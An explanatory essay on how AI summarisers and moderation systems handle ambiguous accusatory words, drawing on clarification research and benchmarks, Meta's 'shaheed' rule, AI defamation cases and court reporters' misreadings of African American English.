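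Writing "about 3 chances in 10" avoids most of these problems, but a single number can look more exact than it is. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual ways of getting a probability from a language model often fail on ambiguous questions. It proposes *imprecise probabilities*, which can express uncertainty about the probability itself, for instance as a range. The flag could then give the probability of abuse as "between 2 and 4 chances in 10". The vagueness matters little to the officer here, because with the costs assumed earlier, asking the tenant what she meant is the best action at both ends of the range.

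## The case for asking what was meant

Only the tenant knows what she meant by "molested". Flagging her letter leaves the question to an officer who may be unable to answer it, whereas asking her one short question can prevent both a false accusation and a missed one. Suppose p, the probability that the writer meant abuse, is 0.3 for each of a hundred letters, and seventy tenants reply, with those who meant abuse as likely to reply as the others. The office can then expect to learn that twenty-one of them are reporting sexual abuse and forty-nine are complaining of a nuisance, which leaves thirty letters in doubt.

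Asking also works when the model's estimate of p is inaccurate. With the figures assumed earlier, asking is the best action for any p between about 0.11 and 0.86, so a model that estimates p at 0.6 when it should be 0.3 is still right to ask. The reply may also reveal something that neither sense of the word covers. The tenant might write that the caretaker kept letting himself into her flat at night, which isn't sexual abuse but is far more serious than knocking on her door about the bins.

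### When people ask

People seem to weigh much the same factors as those in the decision theory. *Act or Clarify* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on when people ask a clarifying question instead of just acting.

In the first, 125 native English speakers chose a reply in everyday scenes. In one, a customer walks into a bar and asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can list every drink, only the cocktails, or only the soft drinks, or can ask what the customer wants. Sometimes the customer almost certainly wanted one kind of drink, and sometimes either kind was equally likely. The bar had either four drinks or eight. A full list always answers the question, but it takes more effort when there are eight drinks.

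With eight drinks, people who didn't know the customer's preference had nearly five times the odds of asking a clarifying question, though the plausible range is about two to twelve times. With four drinks, not knowing the preference made no clear difference to those odds, and people who didn't know it tended to list all the drinks.

The second experiment, with 120 people, used requests. In one scene, a friend in a small kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. Opening the wrong cabinet does no harm, but in another scene a wrong guess could mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

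Some doubt about what the speaker wanted raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more doubt, such as a third cabinet, raised it by only 0.03 points. Ratings for acting straight away fell at both steps, by about 26 points and then another 8. So people seem to consider asking as soon as they notice any real doubt, which suits the caretaker letter, where there are only two main meanings. The risk of a more serious mistake raised the rating for asking less than one might hope, by only about 4.5 points, even though a broken door is much worse than an open cabinet.

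Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the choice through *expected regret*, which is how much someone stands to lose, on average, by taking the best available action now instead of acting with full knowledge. In their model, a person first decides whether the expected regret is high enough to justify a question, and chooses among the other actions only if it isn't. If R is the expected regret, their fitted formula is roughly

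chance of asking = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.6 × (R − 0.18))).

A list of the right kind of drink scores 1 and a list of the wrong kind scores 0. A full list scores 1 minus the effort of reciting it, which the researchers estimated from the answers as 0.11 for four drinks and 0.32 for eight. They also estimated that people gave the less likely preference a 17% chance when the scene favoured one kind, and 49% when it didn't. Putting these averages into the formula gives these results:

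| Scene | Best reply without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four drinks, preference fairly clear | List all four | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, preference unknown | List all four | 0.11 | 44% |
| Eight drinks, preference fairly clear | List the likelier kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Eight drinks, preference unknown | List all eight | 0.32 | 62% |

The bartender has only four drinks and can list them all with very little loss, so he has no reason to find out what the customer wants. The housing office has no reply that is as easy and safe. At p = 0.3, its best option other than asking is a flag, which has an expected regret of 8.5 on the earlier scale. A question would therefore be worth 8.5 if every tenant answered it.

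The model predicted how often people in the first experiment asked, and did so better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the effort. It didn't explain why people tended to pick whichever kind of drink the scene mentioned last, and the researchers haven't fitted it to the second experiment. Participants only imagined these scenes, and none of the examples involved accusing anyone.

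### How a model can decide whether to ask

Several recent methods have language models work out whether a question is worth asking. The value-of-information method from Dong and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It takes a small set of candidate questions.
3. For each question, it imagines the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each one, and works out how well the best action would then do.
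4. It averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
5. If the best question scores above zero, the model asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it stops and acts.

For the caretaker letter, the question "What did he do?" would score well because the answer could change the summary. "Which floor do you live on?" would score zero, no matter how uncertain the model was about the floor, because the answer wouldn't change the summary.

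Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping with details missing from the request. One game combined a low-stakes task (guessing one of 100 animals for a reward of 1) with a high-stakes one (diagnosing one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10). They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's confidence reached a set level, and telling the model to ask when unsure. The scores below are for the combined game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

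| Cost of each question | Score with value of information | Score of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The alternatives had some advantage, since the researchers tried nine settings and kept the best one at each level of penalty for asking a question. Even so, the method lost to them when the penalty was high. It is supposed to decide whether a question is worth asking, but at a penalty of 0.20 it would have done better never to ask. This may be because it relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diseases than for animals. The candidate questions also came from a prepared set, so the results don't show whether a model can write good ones.

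REVOIR, a method from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), has the model write its own clarifying questions. In one test, the model proposed five guesses about what the user meant, weighted them by how well they fitted the conversation, and wrote five candidate questions. It then simulated the user's answers and asked the best question only if doing so was worth more than acting at once. Long messages were penalized because someone has to read or write them.

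One test involved cooking for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model that the benchmark's creators had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that only tried to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

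Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allowed for users who correct a wrong answer without being asked. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, because a quick attempt followed by a correction can take less effort than a question. This suggests that asking matters most when the person can't correct a misreading. Someone chatting with a model sees its reply and can say "no, I meant he was annoying me", but the tenant never sees the summary of her letter, so the office has to ask her what she meant before anyone acts on it.

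Models can also be trained to decide when to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a test in which a shopper refers to an item that could be one of several, such as a jacket in a room full of jackets. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking one well-chosen question and then answering correctly scores 0.9. In their method, one model writes both a question and an answer, and a small add-on is trained to choose between them. This method picked the right number of questions more consistently than two common training methods.

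All these tests used simulated users, who always reply and have no reason to hide what they meant, whereas a frightened tenant might not reply or might have a reason to hide it.

### How often models ask

By default, models often answer when they should ask what the user meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the film. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, although many also called clear questions ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less when they were also given background passages. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date.

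Newer models ask more often, but not reliably. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on web browser tasks for simulated users, who often left out something the task required. On tasks that involved finding information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%. None of the other seven asked more than 5% of the time. On tasks that involved an action, such as sending an email, those two models asked about half the time. Much of that asking came when users had told the model to check with them first, so it can't all be credited to the models' own caution about serious mistakes.

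How often models ask also varies between companies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents ask for clarification, tested three models on 100 workplace tasks each, all with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

*PSEBench* (2026), a test in which models sort reports of incidents that may have harmed patients, is the best counterexample. In 1,362 cases with a fact missing, the leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models asked roughly one question per case, which is about right. Three models built for medicine almost never asked. The test gave models a specific command for asking, which may be part of why the leading ones did well. A housing office could give its summariser a similar command, to be used whenever it is unclear whether a word is meant as an accusation.

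Asking more often doesn't help if the questions are poor. Only 24% of the 609 questions in the browser tests were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its average score on the simulated users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. This was partly because 78% of the simulated users' answers in the main tests added details that weren't in the original task, which real users would presumably do less.

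Models also often fail to ask for missing information in programming work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It found 61.2% of the gaps, and only about half its questions were relevant. The other three models found fewer gaps. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), the best model asked the necessary question 30% of the time when a task needed one, and no model asked both more than 8% of the time when a task needed two. The problem seems fixable, since Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions and it also improved on a kind of task it hadn't trained on.

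Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes 500,000 sessions with its programming assistant, Claude Code. The assistant asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stopped on its own, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This suggests that it can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments, and the figures don't include the times it should have asked but didn't.

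These tests mostly concern missing details rather than words with two senses. Missing details may be easier to notice, because a program can't run with a required value missing, whereas "the caretaker molested me" reads as a complete sentence.

### When nobody can answer

The office can't always ask the tenant what she meant. She may have moved abroad or died before anyone reads the letter, or she may not have signed it. The office can then ask someone who shares her language, just as a colleague who knew everyday Arabic could have explained the construction worker's greeting. But that person knows only how people generally use the word, so their answer can change p but can't settle what the tenant meant.

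Transcription has a similar problem even when the speaker is in the room. Court reporters, who transcribe what people say in court, could ask a witness to repeat or explain a phrase. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld studied reporters in Philadelphia who often misheard African American English. They write that asking clarifying questions is "officially encouraged but de facto strongly discouraged". They don't explain why, but Tsvilodub and colleagues mention that asking a question can make someone look incompetent to a superior, and a reporter may well feel that risk when interrupting in front of a judge.

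Software has no reputation to protect, but it usually can't interrupt a hearing. It could instead mark the doubtful phrase on a screen so that a lawyer can ask about it before the witness leaves. Jones and Kalbfeld also want lawyers to ask such questions, so that judges and juries don't misunderstand a witness. After the hearing, a transcriber working from the recording can only flag the phrase.

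Moderation systems could ask what a post meant, since the user who wrote it is usually still on the platform, but that user is also the one under suspicion. Someone who posted a threat has every reason to say it was a joke, and if guilty and innocent users all give the same answer, it can't be used to tell them apart. Asking works better for the caretaker letter because the tenant isn't the one under suspicion. She may be too frightened to reply, but she has little reason to pretend she meant something else.

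People get tired of questions even when they can answer them. Dong and colleagues say that too many questions frustrate users, but they didn't measure this, and their method gives every question the same penalty, although the tenth is probably more frustrating than the first. In the caretaker example, at p = 0.3, asking the tenant has a benefit of about 6 and a penalty of 4. If the office has already written to her twice that month and the penalty has risen above 6, a flag is the better choice. A model should therefore save its questions for words that could accuse someone and accept some doubt about the rest.

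### Wording the question

A badly worded question can do the same harm as a wrong reading. An office might write to the tenant:

> You say the caretaker molested you. When did he first touch you sexually?

This takes the abuse for granted. If she meant that he pestered her, she now knows that the office suspects him of a sex crime, and she may tell the neighbours. Anyone else who sees the message may take the question itself as evidence, as the students in Swann's experiments did. A question can lead in the other direction too:

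> We think you mean that the caretaker was bothering you. Is that right?

A woman who was reporting abuse may agree to the milder version because she is writing in her second language to the people who run her building, and they have just told her which answer they expect. In the example of a hundred letters, twenty-one of the tenants who reply meant abuse. If four of them accept the milder version, the office misses their reports, and the average loss from asking rises from 6.55 to 8.55, slightly more than the 8.5 for a flag, which needs no reply.

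People who interview possible victims of abuse have long had to deal with this problem. The government guidance for England and Wales, known as Achieving Best Evidence, tells interviewers to let witnesses give an account in their own words first and to follow it with open questions. It treats leading questions as a last resort. A neutral question to the tenant could read:

> Thank you for your letter about the caretaker. Please tell us in your own words what he did. You can write in Spanish or English, or ask to talk to someone in private.

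This message doesn't use "abuse" or "bother", or repeat "molested", the word that caused the confusion. It also includes no promise to keep her answer secret, because the office may have to tell the police.

A question that offers both meanings, such as "Did he bother you, or did he abuse you sexually?", pushes the tenant to choose one of two answers when the truth may be neither, as with the caretaker who lets himself in at night. It also asks her to label what happened before she has described it. Offering both meanings works well in a flag, where the officer needs to know what the word could mean. In a casual conversation with a model about an ordinary word, a choice of two meanings is usually fine and quicker to answer.

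The value-of-information methods don't all fit this advice. Dong and colleagues restrict their model to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because it has to list every possible answer in advance. A system built that way would tend to ask the tenant the kind of question that interviewers avoid. REVOIR simulates answers in ordinary language, so it could in principle evaluate an open question such as "What did he do?", though nobody has tested it on reports of abuse.

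If the caretaker handles the post, a letter from the office asking her about him could put her in danger, so a phone call or a meeting away from the building may be safer. The model should ask only one open question. If she answers that the caretaker touched her, the model should pass on her exact words to someone trained in such interviews and leave any further questions to that person.

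## Which mistake does more harm, and to whom

The caretaker example puts the harm from a false accusation, *A*, at 100 and the harm from a missed one, *M*, at 50. Each figure is the total harm to several people, some of whom suffer far more than others.

| Who is affected | False accusation | Missed accusation |
|---|---|---|
| The accused, such as the caretaker | May lose his job, his reputation or his liberty | Avoids an inquiry, whether or not he did it |
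| The speaker, such as the tenant | Has to take back something she never said | Stays in danger and may think the office ignored her |
| Other possible victims | Wait while investigators pursue an empty case | Meet the same man without any warning |
| The reader, such as the housing officer | Acts against an innocent man | Fails to act and doesn't know it |
| The developer | May face a lawsuit or public anger | Rarely hears about it |

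False accusations are also discovered more often than missed ones. A caretaker who loses his job over a misunderstood word will protest, and someone will then compare the summary with the letter. A report of abuse that the model has summarised as a complaint about pestering stays in the file unchecked. Suppose a model makes a hundred errors of each kind, and its developer hears about ninety of the false accusations and ten of the missed ones. The developer will think false accusations are nine times as common and will probably adjust the model towards the benign reading, even if missed accusations do more harm.

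On social media, missing the serious meaning can do more harm than wrongly assuming it. That meaning usually accuses the person who wrote the post. Wrongly removing a post upsets one user, but leaving up praise for a massacre can help a terrorist group recruit. For years, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, treated one Arabic word with that risk in mind.

### Meta's rule on "shaheed"

People usually translate *shaheed* as "martyr". Some people use it to praise terrorists who died carrying out attacks, while others use it for soldiers, people who died in accidents, or the victims of an attack. The New Zealand government used its plural for the people killed in the Christchurch mosque shootings. Shaheed is also a first name, and many languages have borrowed the word from Arabic.

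Meta keeps an unpublished list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, which draws on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. If a post called anyone on the list "shaheed", Meta presumed that the writer was praising that person and removed the post. It made no exception for news reports or condemnations, although it made such exceptions elsewhere in the same policy. Each removal also gave the user a "severe strike", and these strikes could quickly lead to a suspended account. Meta estimated that the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase.

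Meta began to review the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree on a new one. In February 2023 it put the question to the Oversight Board, an independent body it funds to review its content decisions. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, gives examples of posts that Meta would remove under the rule. In one, a resident complains about a local road named after someone on the list. In another, a human rights defender describes how a state executed a listed man without trial. A family mourning a relative who died in a terrorist attack could also lose their post by mistake if it named the attackers. In the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Loosen Restriction on Online Speech in Arabic-speaking and Muslim Communities*, co-chair Helle Thorning-Schmidt worried that journalists would avoid reporting on listed groups for fear of removals.

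Meta chose a blunt rule because moderators can apply it quickly and consistently to a huge number of posts, whereas working out what each writer meant takes time and produces its own mistakes. But removing every post that calls a listed person "shaheed" is right only if leaving up praise of violence is much worse than removing an innocent post. If one in ten of these posts praises violence, leaving up praise has to be more than nine times as bad, and if one in a hundred does, more than ninety-nine times as bad.

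The Board couldn't establish that share. It commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and only two supported Hamas. But nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties and mentioned nobody on Meta's list, so the rule wouldn't have applied to them. The researchers also couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed. The study is good evidence that people seldom use the word as praise in general, but it provides little evidence of how often they mean it as praise when they apply it to a Hamas commander.

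The Board concluded that the presumption restricted speech disproportionately. It told Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule, such as the ban on glorifying violence, or contained one of three signals:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that the writer intends to carry or use a weapon, or that others should
- a reference to an attack on Meta's list

Even then, Meta should leave up news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta had proposed six signals, including military language and references to looting or arson, but the Board thought these would catch too many innocent posts. Under the new rule, a moderator can no longer infer praise from the word alone and has to find something else in the post that points to it.

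Meta first tested the three signals on real posts from countries where people often use the word. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024) reports that initial results indicated the signals and the other rules caught the most potentially harmful posts, but it gives no figures. In July 2024 Meta agreed to make the change in full. The Oversight Board welcomed Meta's commitment to carry out five of the Board's seven recommendations fully, but asked for more openness about the subjects of the other two, which were how Meta compiles the list and how it measures its mistakes.

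The Board's data team later counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), the daily number of these posts rose by 19.5% from March–August 2024 to October 2024–April 2025. The team had collected 31,498 posts. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites the rise as a measure of the change's effect on free expression.

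The Board didn't publish a breakdown by meaning, so the figure doesn't show how many of the additional posts praised terrorism. It also doesn't show how many of them the old rule would have removed, and it leaves out posts with smaller audiences, which presumably include most people's posts about a dead relative. The news also changed between the two periods. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader in late September 2024 and Hamas's leader in mid-October, and the fighting in Lebanon could have increased the use of the word regardless of Meta's rule.

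CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) argues in detail against the change. CyberWell, which monitors antisemitism online, accepts that the word has innocent uses, but it found posts using it to honour a founding commander of Hamas's military wing and members of Hezbollah. The Board relied on Meta's other rules to catch such posts, and CyberWell objects that Meta doesn't enforce those rules well enough. The objection is fair, but the posts were online while the ban was still in force, so they are also evidence that the ban worked badly. An earlier CyberWell sample of 300 posts can't show how common such praise is, because it included only posts that already seemed likely to be antisemitic.

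Other critics care less about how often the word is used as praise than about the effect of that praise. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, quoted in JNS's *Antisemitism watchdog slams Meta’s move to end ban on ‘shaheed’*, objected that the word honours people who "murder, maim and terrorize". A minority of the Board's members wanted to keep the ban or adopt a stricter alternative. Some of them argued that, with so little data on either kind of error, Meta should err on the side of safety. That view is reasonable if *M* is very large, but it would subject millions of people who mean no harm to restrictions because the data is missing.

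Critics on the other side think Meta changed too little. SMEX, a digital rights group, complained that Meta still hadn't published its list or explained its thresholds for automatic removal. Complaints about removals have continued. The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026) covers a report alleging 3,520 cases of suspended accounts, restrictions and reduced visibility, though the cases aren't specifically about this word.

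### Interpretative injustice

The resident with the bad road loses a post, and Meta also treats the complaint as praise for a terrorist. The philosopher Peet describes a related wrong, *interpretative injustice*, in *Epistemic Injustice in Utterance Interpretation*. It occurs when a listener relies on a prejudiced stereotype and so takes a speaker to have said something the speaker never meant.

Peet adapts an example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a black man in 1930s Alabama stands trial for a rape he didn't commit. Suppose he explains why he went to his accuser's home by saying, "She seemed vulnerable." He means that she needed help, but a white listener who overhears him and thinks of black men as predators thinks he is admitting that he saw an easy target.

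Peet explains this using *relevance theory*, which holds that listeners consider possible meanings in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that seems relevant enough. A stereotype can make the serious meaning come to mind first. The listener then accepts it without considering the innocent one or noticing that they made a choice.

Peet lists several harms to the speaker. The first is *silencing*, in which he tries to tell people something he knows and they don't receive it. Listeners also hold him responsible for a statement he didn't make, and having to defend himself can be exhausting and humiliating. The damage then spreads to other members of his group. If listeners keep misinterpreting what these people say as false or foolish, they will think they have good evidence that the group is unreliable, when the mistakes are the listeners' own.

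Asking the speaker what he meant may not help. In Peet's continuation of the example, the man explains that the woman "seemed like she needed a man", meaning someone to do heavy work around the house. The same stereotype leads listeners to misread that answer, and any further explanation looks like an attempt to retract a confession. A model with a similar bias could misread the reply to its own clarifying question, which is another reason to pass on the tenant's exact words.

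Believing speakers more readily doesn't solve the problem either. The philosopher Miranda Fricker recommends that listeners who suspect themselves of prejudice raise their estimate of a speaker's credibility. Peet points out that if they have misunderstood the speaker, they will now believe something she never said. If a housing office trains officers to take reports of abuse seriously, and the model writes "abused" where a tenant meant "bothered", the officers will be surer of an accusation the tenant never made.

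Peet's evidence for how often this happens is weaker than his account of the harm. He cites a study in which people rated identical business pitches as more logical and factual when men presented them, and he infers that the listeners understood the women's pitches differently. But they may have understood the pitches the same way and thought less of the women. Not every mistake about a group is an injustice of this kind, either. The Spanish verb *molestar*, "to bother", is real evidence about what the tenant meant. It would be prejudice if, for example, she described the caretaker touching her and an officer still took her to mean "bothered" because he thinks foreign women exaggerate.

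### Reports of abuse that nobody recognises

People who report abuse often don't call it that. A child may say only that she doesn't want to be alone with her uncle, and an adult may write that the caretaker is "too friendly" and wait to see how the office reacts before saying more. Shame and fear make vague words easier to use, and young children may not know the exact ones.

Sometimes the right word doesn't exist yet. Peet repeats Fricker's example of sexual harassment. Until the idea entered public discussion, women who experienced it had trouble explaining the wrong to others, or even identifying it clearly themselves. A word can also be familiar in one community but unknown to the officials who read letters from that community. Some people say less than they could because they expect a listener to misunderstand them and do harm as a result, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls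 *testimonial smothering*. Peet adds that children and newcomers are less able to foresee such misunderstandings, so they may speak freely and suffer for it.

A mild word is therefore weaker evidence of a mild event than it seems. Suppose 10 of every 100 complaints about caretakers concern abuse, half of those 10 use a vague phrase such as "he bothers me", and every complaint about an ordinary nuisance does too. Five of the 95 vague complaints are then about abuse, so the vague wording only lowers p from 10% to about 5%. With the values assumed earlier, the office should still treat the letter as a nuisance complaint if *M* is 50, but should ask the tenant what happened if *M* is 500.

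When nobody recognises a report of abuse, the person who made it may think it was understood and ignored. The 12-year-old girl in Fontes and Plummer's account, whose mother and minister refused to believe her, at least knew that they had understood her. A tenant who receives a polite reply about the hours for building work may conclude that the office knows about the abuse and doesn't care. If she never writes again, she also loses any later chance to be heard.

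The milder reading can also hide a pattern. Suppose three tenants write separately that the same caretaker "molested" them, and each letter has a 30% chance of reporting abuse. If the letters' meanings are independent, the chance that at least one tenant is reporting abuse is about 66%. It would be lower if the letters tend to mean the same thing, but it can't fall below 30%. A model that writes "bothered" three times leaves the office with three minor complaints and no sign that together they might indicate something worse.

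### Lawsuits over accusations by AI systems

People falsely accused by an AI system can sue for defamation, and by late 2026 a few courts had ruled on such claims. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a survey from Taiwan, lists the status of five disputes as of 15 November 2026. The table adds a German case.

| Dispute | What the person or company complained of | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters and OpenAI, US | ChatGPT said that a legal complaint accused him of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
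| Robby Starbuck and Meta, US | Meta AI said that he took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021 | Settled in August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck and Google, US | Google's models produced false accusations of sexual assault | A judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| Wolf River Electric and Google, US | A search summary said that the state attorney general was suing the company | Returned to a state court in January 2026 |
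| Brian Hood and OpenAI, Australia | ChatGPT said that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the scandal | He threatened to sue in 2023 but didn't |
| A publisher and Google, Germany | A search summary said that the publisher ran subscription scams | Interim injunction in May 2026; Google said it would appeal |

The Walters case is the closest to the caretaker letter, because a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and the summary included an accusation that the complaint didn't contain. A Georgia court still ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist didn't believe the summary and a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered harm. A caretaker might do better on two of these points if a housing officer believed the summary and suspended him.

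The decision in Starbuck's case against Google settles much less, because Judge Adams didn't rule on whether Google is liable. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this early stage on ordinary principles.

The German court went further and held Google directly liable for its AI summaries (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that Google could check a summary against its source pages without contacting anyone, and had failed to do so even after the publishers complained. This reasoning may not last, because Google plans to appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*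 (2026) reported in June.

The complaints in these disputes were about accusations that the systems had allegedly made up, not about a word with two senses. The tenant really did write "molested", so checking the summary against her letter would only confirm the word, unless the check also looked for a second meaning. An English judge would first have to give the summary one meaning, as in *Stocker v Stocker*. A summary that gives both readings and makes clear that they come from a single word should be easier to defend than one that reports abuse as a fact.

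Defamation law also gives developers who worry mainly about lawsuits a reason to prefer the benign reading, even where a missed accusation does more harm. The caretaker can sue for defamation over a false accusation, but the tenant can't if the model turns her report of abuse into a complaint about noise. She would need some other claim, such as negligence, and would first have to find out what the summary said.

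### How errors fall on one group

A policy can look reasonable in every case even though most of its mistakes affect the same people. Suppose a model summarises 100,000 letters in which tenants say someone "molested" them. Native English speakers wrote 90,000 of the letters, and 95% of these report abuse. Spanish speakers wrote the other 10,000, and 30% of these report abuse.

If the model has no information about the writers' first languages, it interprets the word as abuse in every letter, because that is the meaning in 88.5% of them. This produces 4,500 false accusations from the English speakers' letters and 7,000 from the Spanish speakers'. The Spanish speakers wrote a tenth of the letters, but their letters produce about 61% of the false accusations.

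Telling the model each writer's first language reduces total errors from 11,500 to 7,500. The model now gives the more likely reading for each group, so it writes "abused" for English speakers and "bothered" for Spanish speakers. But it misses all 3,000 Spanish speakers who meant abuse and none of the English speakers who did. Among Spanish speakers, the harm shifts from the men they write about to the women who need help.

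Asking all the Spanish speakers what happened would prevent most of this. If 70% reply, the office learns what 7,000 of them meant and can flag the other 3,000 letters. That is much fairer, though not perfectly so, because Spanish speakers have to write twice and wait longer for help.

Meta's rule on "shaheed" had a similar effect. It applied to every user, but Arabic speakers and speakers of languages that borrowed the word use it far more than anyone else. The Board thought the rule also encouraged mistakes beyond its scope, because moderators used to treating a word as forbidden will sometimes remove it from posts about people who aren't on the list. People and software also misread some dialects more often than others, which adds to the errors affecting the same speakers.

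Repetition makes the difference larger. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1% of posts containing a certain word and suspends an account after three removals in a year. Someone who uses the word in 10 posts a year has roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of being wrongly suspended. Someone who uses it in 300 posts has a 58% chance, although the error rate for each post is the same.

Human readers make such mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. If one officer misreads a tenant's English, a colleague may understand her next letter. But a model used by hundreds of offices will tend to misread her the same way each time, and moving to another building won't help if the new landlord uses the same model.

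An overall accuracy figure can hide these mistakes. In the example, the model given the writers' first languages reads 92.5% of the letters correctly but misses every Spanish speaker's report of abuse. To see this, an office has to count false and missed accusations separately for each group. The Board asked Meta for accuracy figures comparable across languages or regions, and Meta replied that it didn't expect to be able to share them.

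## How often people and machines misread dialect

Misunderstandings are harder to notice when the speaker and the listener use different dialects of the same language than when one of them has a different first language. A housing officer who knows that a tenant's first language is Spanish, for example, may suspect that a word has been misunderstood. The best measurements of how often dialect is misread come from American courts, where many witnesses and defendants speak African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar. When the Linguistic Society of America announced a study by Jones and Kalbfeld, it noted that listeners who misunderstand the dialect often don't realize it.

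### What court reporters wrote down

Jones, Kalbfeld, Hancock and Clark tested 27 court reporters, a third of the official pool in Philadelphia. Court reporters must be certified as 95% or 98% accurate, depending on the certifying body, but the tests mostly use the speech of lawyers and judges. Nine native speakers of African American English from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech and chosen to cover 13 features of the dialect's grammar.

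The reporters heard each sentence twice, at high volume, and then had ten seconds of silence. They wrote down what they heard and paraphrased it in "classroom English". They said that the sound was better than in court, that the voices were like those they heard at work, and that they had more than enough time.

On average they got 82.9% of the words right, but only 59.5% of the sentences. Nobody reached 95% on either measure. The best reporter got 91.2% of the words and the worst 58.4%, according to Criminal Legal News. In 31% of the sentences, the errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. The reporters correctly paraphrased only 33%. (The researchers' own summary also says that paraphrases failed 77% of the time, which doesn't fit with that figure.)

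Some reporters transcribed every word of a sentence correctly but explained its meaning wrongly, and a few did the reverse. So a model that summarises a perfect transcript can still get the meaning wrong.

| What the speaker said | What it means | What a reporter wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "He don't be in that neighborhood" | He isn't usually in that neighbourhood | "We going to be in this neighborhood" |
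| "Mark sister friend been got married" | A friend of Mark's sister got married a long time ago | "Wallets is the friend big" |
| "He be done gone to bed when I be getting off work" | He has usually gone to bed by the time I finish work | "He is going to bed when I get off work" |

The first sentence uses *habitual "be"*, which marks something that happens regularly. "He be working" means he usually works, while "he working" means he is working now. The reporter seems to have heard "don't" as "going to", which changed a statement that a man stays away into a statement about a plan to turn up.

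The second uses *stressed "been"*, which puts an event or the start of a state in the distant past. "She been married" means she married long ago and is still married, but speakers of other dialects tend to think the marriage is over. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that "been" was also mistaken for the name "Ben", which added a person to the sentence.

The third combines habitual "be" with "done", which marks a completed action. If the speaker finishes work at eleven, the man is in bed before eleven in the original but up until eleven in the transcript. Alger (2021), in *More Than What Meets the Ear*, repeats the researchers' warning that such an error "could make or break an alibi".

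Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. There was weak evidence that they handled the accents better, but they still struggled with the grammar, and they often made a point of saying they didn't speak like that. Jones suggested to The Philadelphia Inquirer that some may live among people who don't use these forms, or may know the forms and share the general disapproval of them.

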